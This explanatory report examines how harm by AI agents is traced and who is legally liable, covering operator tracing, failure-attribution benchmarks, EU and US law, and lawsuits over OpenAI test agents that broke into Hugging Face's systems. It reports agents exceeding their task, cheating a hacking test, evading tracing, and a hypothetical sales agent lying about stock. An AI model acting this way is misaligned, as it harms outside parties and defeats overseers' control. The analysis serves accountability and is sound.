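An operator who wants to stay hidden can have another program rewrite all incoming text, which destroys any exact code in it. Chocron and colleagues therefore use properties that usually survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood, a topic and a habit of speech. The authority secretly chooses several of these, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. When each conversation contained five properties and any three counted as a match, the method found 96.4 per cent of the marked sessions, and 83.1 per cent after general rephrasing. The rate fell to 19.2 per cent if the operator knew the full list of possible properties and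 replaced each one it recognised.

Using nine properties made evasion harder. In one such test, replacing every recognised property still left 84.7 per cent of conversations traceable and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers the agent might need for its task.

False matches are a bigger problem than they appear from these figures. At the five-property setting, 1.5 per cent of unmarked conversations also matched. If a provider had 10,000 sessions open during the search period, about 150 innocent ones would match alongside the right one. Requiring a match on six of nine properties reduces this to about 20, but finds only 79 per cent of marked conversations. A match is therefore a reason to look at an account, but it doesn't prove who did what. Chocron and colleagues accept this, and want the provider to review each match before acting on it.

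The method cannot trace agents that run entirely on the operator's own computers. It would probably have worked on MJ Rathbun, which read and answered comments on GitHub. A maintainer could have put a code in a comment, and whichever provider was serving the agent then could have found it. If the agent had used the same provider when it wrote the post, that provider's logs might also have shown whether the operator had asked for the attack.

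Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to identify themselves and be traceable to their owners, and that require websites to enforce this. Each agent could show a registered number, like a car's number plate, and only a registry would know whose it was. This would have helped with a careless operator who had nothing to hide. A malicious one could leave the number off or copy someone else's, unless websites turned away agents without a valid number and could reliably tell agents from people. Agents could prove that a number was theirs by signing messages with a secret key, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose avoids registering everyone, but it can identify an operator only after someone has complained. Under either system, identifying the operator would not establish whether they intended harm.

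### Software that looks for the decisive step

Transcripts may be too long for anyone to read, so researchers have tested whether AI tools can find the agent and the step that caused a failure. The best-known test, a 2025 benchmark called Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, with human notes on which agent went wrong and at which step. In the original study, the best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for finding the exact step was right in only 14.2 per cent.

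Results have improved since then. Besides the more elaborate method it proposes, *DeFA* (2026) includes a simple one that reads a run one step at a time. With three models, the simple method found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of the Who&When cases and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tracks how errors spread, reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares. All of these methods are still markedly worse at finding the step than at naming the agent. Training can help a good deal with naming the agent. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use its tools better, and on one benchmark it named the responsible agent 14 percentage points more often than the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

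The scores can mislead. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, replays a successful run partway and then inserts an error, so the right answer is known for each of its 12,326 failed runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. Three general-purpose models found the faulty step in 56 to 59 per cent of them. A simple word-counting program found it in all 311. The program looked at each step separately, so it could not have noticed one step contradicting another, and the inserted errors evidently had a recognisable style.

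In nearly all of these runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. A different benchmark also includes mistakes that agents made without interference, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each gave the right answer for 54.5 per cent of these. That figure is probably a better guide to accuracy in a real investigation than the near-perfect scores.

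*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that earlier tests underrated AI attribution tools by accepting only one. If the forecasting rule caused the false shortage, for example, an analyst could blame the factory's third enquiry or the supplier's decision to count it as new demand, because the price might have stayed at 500,000 dollars if either had not happened.

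These tools already help people decide which parts of a long transcript to read first, but they are much too unreliable to identify the party at fault in court. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it, so they want investigators to confirm the judgement with a rerun. Even if a tool correctly located the false email, that would not show whether anyone meant to deceive.

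### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some of these records, but only for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for selecting job applicants and judging whether people can repay loans. Developers must design these systems to log events automatically. Developers and operators must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Developers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. They normally have up to 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also investigate, and until they inform the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. AI Investigations notes that the Act does not explain how to investigate.

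These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice report serious incidents, describing the chain of events and analysing the root cause.

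None of this would help the factory much. An agent that negotiates the price of pumps is probably not high-risk, and a $100,000 overpayment is unlikely to count as a serious incident. In ordinary trade between companies, most records will be ones that the companies or their AI providers chose to keep.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Transcripts are cheap to store. One of a million tokens takes about four megabytes, so a company with a thousand such runs a day would collect roughly 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Complete copies of an agent's working environment take far more space, and paying people to examine the records costs even more than storing them. A sensible compromise is to keep every transcript but save the whole environment only when an agent is about to do something costly or hard to reverse.

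Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. An agent's logs may contain customers' addresses, medical details or passwords, and a thief who breaks in gets whatever the company has kept. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a limited period, and for longer when an agent has access to money or other sensitive tools. Incident reports would contain only redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for the full logs if the case justified it. This seems right for most purposes, but the period should be longer than victims usually take to notice the harm, and thirty days was too short for the pump sale.

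Trade secrets make it hard for the two sides to exchange logs directly. The sales agent's transcript may contain the lowest price the supplier would accept, and the purchasing agent's transcript may contain the highest price the factory would pay. Either side could use the other's figure in later negotiations. An independent expert could read both transcripts and report only on the disputed claim, and a court might handle it the same way. Access to the model is more sensitive, but Ezell and colleagues suggest that AI companies let investigators work on their premises or through a restricted connection.

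The factory and the supplier could settle most of this before they trade. Their contract could require both to keep full transcripts for a year, number every message and exchange the latest hash codes with each order. It could also name an expert who may read both logs if either side complains. An honest supplier would lose little by agreeing, and if a supplier refused, the factory could require a person to approve each purchase.

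## Who is liable when no person intended the harm

Suppose an independent expert reads both logs of the pump sale, reruns the sales agent and finds that the agent had learned to say falsely that there was a shortage, without anyone ordering it to. The factory has still overpaid by 100,000 dollars, so its lawyer needs a legal claim that does not require anyone to have intended to cheat.

### The pump sale in criminal and civil law

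Prosecutors could charge fraud if the sales manager had told the agent to invent shortages. American wire fraud requires a person who intends to defraud, and the manager would be that person. The supplier would probably be guilty too, because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in their work and for its benefit. If the agent learned to lie, the two rules reinforced each other or the warehouse feed failed, there is nobody to charge unless someone at the supplier knew what was happening and let it continue. Criminal law also covers people who help others commit a crime, as Just Security explains, but an agent is not a person, so nobody can be its accomplice.

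Civil fraud covers slightly more cases. The factory would have to show that someone at the supplier knew the claim was false, or did not care whether it was true, and intended the factory to rely on it. A manager who had heard complaints about invented shortages and never checked them might meet that test, but one who honestly trusted the agent would not.

In a negligence claim, the court would ask whether the supplier had taken reasonable care. The supplier might have failed to compare the agent's emails with the stock figures before putting it to work, or to notice that its forecast counted one customer's three enquiries as three sales. If the feed failed, someone perhaps should have questioned why the stock figure fell from 4,000 pumps to 40 overnight. The factory's own agent kept enquiring as the price rose, so a court might find the factory partly to blame and reduce its damages. The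 claim would face a bigger obstacle in many American courts, which reject negligence claims between the parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial.

Product liability is strict in most American states, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists the usual grounds: a defective design, a manufacturing defect, and a missing or ineffective warning. An agent that learns to lie could well have a defective design, if the court accepts that software is a product. But these rules mainly protect people who are injured or whose property is damaged. The factory lost only money, so it would probably get nothing from the AI company this way.

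The factory's best route is contract law, where intent hardly matters. If a seller's false statement about something important persuades a buyer to agree, American courts generally let the buyer cancel, even if the seller believed the statement. The supplier would repay 600,000 dollars, and the factory would return the pumps or, if it had already installed them, pay what they were worth. If it paid the normal price of 500,000 dollars, it would recover the 100,000 dollars it had lost.

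The supplier could not easily disown the email. Most American states have adopted a uniform statute that lets programs make a contract even if no person reviews its terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

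| Claim | Who pays if the manager ordered the lie | Who pays if no person intended it | Does intent change who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud | The manager and probably the supplier | Nobody | Yes |
| Civil fraud | The manager and the supplier | Nobody, unless someone did not care whether the claim was true | Usually |
| Negligence | The supplier, though fraud is the stronger claim | The supplier, if it was careless and the court allows a claim for financial loss | Rarely |
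| Product liability | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | No |
| Cancelling the contract | The supplier | The supplier | No |

Insurance and liability caps can affect whether the factory gains by proving intent. Liability policies normally exclude harm that the insured person meant to cause, so an insurer might pay for a careless statement but not for a lie the supplier ordered. If the supplier is nearly bankrupt, the factory may therefore be better off not proving intent. If the contract caps the supplier's liability, the factory has a reason to prove it, because courts rarely apply such a cap to a company's own fraud.

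### Why hacking law fits autonomous agents badly

Hugging Face had no contract to cancel, and Above the Law reports that it contacted law enforcement after detecting the intrusion. The obvious statute was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The provision that fits best makes it an offence for a person to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the agents' actions would probably have fallen under the Act if a human had performed them.

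Under some of the Act's other offences, an intruder can be guilty of causing damage recklessly, or in some cases without any fault about the damage. But these offences also require intentional access. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI's staff were reckless about what their agents might break would still have to prove that someone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. A separate offence covers people who knowingly send out a program or command and intentionally cause damage with it, but nothing published suggests that OpenAI's staff wanted to damage anything.

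Schneier on Security compared the attack to the 1988 Morris worm and asked why OpenAI should not face charges under the Act. A jury convicted Morris, who argued on appeal that he had not intended the damage. The appeal court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, which was the worm's purpose. The same rule helps OpenAI's staff because, as far as anyone has shown, they intended the agents to attack only the programs in the test.

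Most commentators doubt that a prosecution would succeed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the main reason, that no human decided to break in, and adds that the attack did little real damage. It also quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might be more eager to bring a case if the agents had come from a Chinese company. That may be true, but they would have the same trouble proving intent.

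Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the Tech Policy Lab, which he co-directs, says the company or an individual would have to be at least reckless to be criminally liable. He explains this as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge, and much harder to prove than conscious disregard of a risk. Prosecutors would also need to prove that particular people had this state of mind. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew, but courts are reluctant to find that a company had criminal intent when no single employee did. That would matter at OpenAI, where different teams had seen different warning signs.

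Congress could extend the Act to people who recklessly release an agent. That would cover a laboratory that ignored repeated escapes, but it could also cover someone whose shopping agent accidentally entered a closed part of a website. Laurent Sacharoff argues in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* that the Act already covers too much, and that courts should limit it by paying more attention to the defendant's state of mind. A narrower offence of recklessly testing agents that can hack would avoid most of this overreach.

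### What the court decided in Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeal ruling on AI agents under the Act concerned a shopping assistant. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy things for the user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send Amazon's website a label showing that an AI agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block the agent. Amazon sued under the federal Act and a similar Californian statute. In March 2026 a trial judge, who had described the decision as close, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued.

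The appeal court for California and other western states cancelled that order on 4 August. Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the opinion for the three judges, that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, on the user's own computer, communicates with Amazon. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system, and Smith concluded that the user had done this with the Assistant's help. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. Smith classed the Assistant as a tool, however advanced it is, so it could not have accessed a computer in the legal sense.

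Amazon reasonably countered that the Assistant's independent actions should count as Perplexity's, because the user only asks for a product and Perplexity's servers decide how to get it. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same appeal court held Power Ventures liable. Power had its users' permission to send messages through Facebook, but kept sending them after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused their analysis on whether it had permission.

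Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping this way. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The Californian statute also covers someone who causes a computer "to be accessed", but Smith held that the user was the relevant person there too.

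The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it did not create a new legal regime for AI agents or decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, including negligence and other civil wrongs. He also left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

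### An agent outside its task

Smith could attribute the access to the user because the user wanted the Assistant to enter the store. But suppose a user asks for cheap batteries, and the Assistant guesses an employee's password and creates a discount code. Neither the user nor anyone at Perplexity chose to enter the staff system, so there may be nobody who accessed it intentionally, although Techdirt reads the ruling as meaning that a person always does the accessing and the hard part is working out which one.

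The Hugging Face attack had no separate user. OpenAI had trained the models, set the task and run the agents, so it could not point to a customer as Perplexity did. If the agents were tools, a court might find it easier to say that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's computers. The court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done so intentionally, since a driver who loses control of a car can drive it through a shop window without meaning to.

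### Judging the people behind the agent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that rules based on intention could exempt AI programs, which have no intentions. They want courts to use objective standards, which depend on what a reasonable person would have done or foreseen. A court could judge the people who design and use a program by that standard, or it could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Their best reason is that replacing a salesperson with software should not reduce what a company owes its customers. People would readily call it fraud if a human had told the factory there was a shortage while looking at a full warehouse.

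The strongest reply is that a presumption of intent can be wrong, and a rerun can sometimes show that it is. The supplier could foresee that a warehouse feed would occasionally fail. If a court presumed from this that the agent intended the result, the court would treat a broken feed as a lie and might add punitive damages. Objective standards therefore seem right for deciding whether the factory gets its money back. When deciding on punishment, courts should consider evidence of what the agent was aiming for and what people knew about it.

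Another proposal is to treat the operator like an employer. A delivery company pays for its drivers' careless collisions even if it chose and trained the drivers well. It profits from the driving, and having to pay gives it a reason to supervise. The same rule would suit the pump sale, because a salesperson who lies about stock to get a better price is still trying to make a sale for the supplier.

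However, an employer generally pays only if the employee committed a wrong, and fraud requires knowing that a statement is false or being indifferent to whether it is true. A court would have to decide whether an agent is capable of either. Employers also don't usually pay for harm that employees cause while acting purely for their own purposes. OpenAI ran the test to get an accurate measurement of what its agents could do, and the agents cheated to pass it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents stopped working for the company when they began to cheat. So the agents' intent could still decide whether OpenAI is liable under this rule.

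Operators object on more practical grounds that a small supplier renting an AI model cannot inspect or retrain it, and so may have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have found. But employers cannot see what their employees are thinking either, and they can still buy insurance, limit what an employee may agree to and check the results. The supplier could do the same with its agent.

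### Making developers pay without fault

The objection from small operators is one reason to make developers strictly liable. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating, a flaw no customer could have discovered or corrected. A developer can also spread the cost of rare accidents across everyone who pays for its models.

Economists give a further reason for strict liability, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980. Suppose a developer plans a dangerous test that is worth 600,000 dollars to it. Even with every reasonable precaution, the test has a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 million dollars of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is 1 million dollars. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes those precautions owes nothing if the harm happens, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to lose 400,000 dollars, so it cancels the test. Both rules encourage developers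 to take precautions, but strict liability also discourages them from running tests whose expected harm exceeds their value.

The case against strict liability is strongest when operators also influence the harm. If the supplier connected the sales agent to an unreliable stock feed, the AI company would pay for a problem it could not see, and the supplier would have less reason to repair the feed. Developers might respond by refusing to serve riskier customers or by raising everyone's prices. A rule that covered only harm the operator had not caused would be fairer, but the parties would argue about who caused the harm.

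The SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hugging Face is clearly a third party. The factory dealt with the agent but not with its developer, so whether it counts as a third party would depend on the final wording.

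The word "unintended" could also give a developer a reason to argue that an operator or an outsider meant the harm, because the action would then not count as unintended. In the pump sale, the AI company might accuse the supplier's manager of ordering the lie, while the manager might blame the model. The court would then need the same transcripts and change histories as in a fraud case.

### Why some would keep fault

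Defenders of negligence liability say it gives developers and operators a clear incentive to be careful. A company that tests its agents, limits their access and monitors their logs will usually not have to pay damages. Courts can also apply negligence law without a new statute, and negligence becomes easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Calo says showing that someone could have anticipated an attack like the one on Hugging Face "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

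OpenAI had some warning before that attack. The paper introducing ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking, came out on 11 May 2026. seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the paper had co-authors from OpenAI and documented that agents looked for weaknesses other than the one they had been assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had obtained the other 90 without using the assigned weakness. Using the wrong weakness is far milder than attacking another company, but the result was a good reason not to rely on instructions to keep the agents within the test.

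The main weakness of a fault rule is that the first victims of a new kind of failure may get nothing, because nobody could have foreseen the failure. They also need evidence of what the developer knew and which precautions it rejected, most of which the developer holds.

Neither rule seems best for every case. The factory chose to deal with the supplier, could have asked for a contract that protected it, and can probably cancel the sale without proving fault. Hugging Face had no dealings with OpenAI over the test and no chance to refuse the risk. Strict liability is easier to justify in that case, especially because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so no one else could have taken precautions inside the test.

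### What California and the EU have changed

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer defend a civil claim by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. The statute does not create a new claim, and defendants can still dispute the cause of the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it or blame someone else's negligence. The supplier could still argue that it had no reason to expect the agent to lie, although that argument can rest on almost the same facts as the barred defence that the agent acted on its own. The statute's main effect may be to make defendants describe their testing and supervision, which a court needs to know about.

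The EU has gone further for consumers. Its Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable without fault for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A harmful habit that an agent learned could therefore count as a defect even if nobody put it there. Manufacturers can still escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

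Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so neither Hugging Face nor the factory could use it. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, might have helped European businesses more. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. Businesses in the EU therefore still depend mostly on their contracts and on each country's rules about fault.

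### Proving a case from the other side's logs

A claimant normally has to prove every part of the claim. The factory has the false email and can show that the warehouse was full, which may be enough to start a case. American federal courts require details of an alleged fraud but let the claimant describe the other side's state of mind in general terms. The factory could then get the sales agent's transcripts and instructions through discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. It could also subpoena the AI company.

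Discovery cannot recover a log that no longer exists. A company's duty to keep records generally begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then destroys electronic records to deprive the other side of them, a federal court can presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. If the company was merely careless, the court can only make up for the other side's disadvantage. If an automatic system deleted the transcripts after 30 days, before the factory complained, there would probably be no penalty, and the factory would have less evidence.

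English law would help the factory more. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a company whose false statement leads another to make a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. If the feed had failed, the supplier could show that it was usually reliable. If the agent had learned to lie, the supplier would have to explain how it could reasonably have believed in a shortage when its own system showed 4,000 pumps. A missing transcript would hurt the supplier, because the supplier has the burden of proof.

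Under the EU's product directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The abandoned AI Liability Directive had similar rules for fault-based claims, but its disclosure rule covered only high-risk AI and would probably have excluded a pump-selling agent.

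A presumption can also be unfair to a company that deleted transcripts because they contained customers' private details, or because it had no reason to expect a dispute. But only the supplier can keep its own logs, and it can do so cheaply. The English approach therefore seems better suited to agents that negotiate contracts. A supplier with a good explanation can still win, and it has a reason to keep the records that support that explanation.

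### Hugging Face and the suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action "at this time", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). He still wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

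Instead, a public-interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a Californian court on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant sue over a business practice that breaks another law, if the practice cost the claimant money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission or causing such access. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

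LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and, separately, that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The transcripts contain good evidence for the first allegation, since many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. But after the Perplexity ruling, an agent's knowledge may matter little by itself. California's hacking statute applies to a person who knowingly causes unauthorised access, so LASST will probably have to prove what people at OpenAI knew. State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a Californian statute, but they may find it persuasive.

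LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended, which are strong evidence of carelessness. But to show willful blindness, LASST would normally need evidence that someone suspected the agents were breaking into outside computers and deliberately avoided finding out. The warnings OpenAI's staff saw in June and July make that possible but do not prove it.

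California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that the state can win without proving that anyone wanted the agents to attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, and of misleading people about how safely it tests its models. The state seeks an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of 2,500 dollars per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory faces.

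Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether those incidents help show that the attack was foreseeable depends on when OpenAI learned of them, since only those it knew about before July could have warned it of the danger to Hugging Face. Incidents it learned of later still support an order to prevent further attacks.

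The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August had also demanded that it preserve evidence, Forkast reports. Florida had sued OpenAI earlier, mainly over harm from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two each for negligence and product liability, so the case may help decide whether an AI model counts as a product. In September Florida also asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

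As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff over the Hugging Face attack, and no court appears to have decided whether the company is liable.
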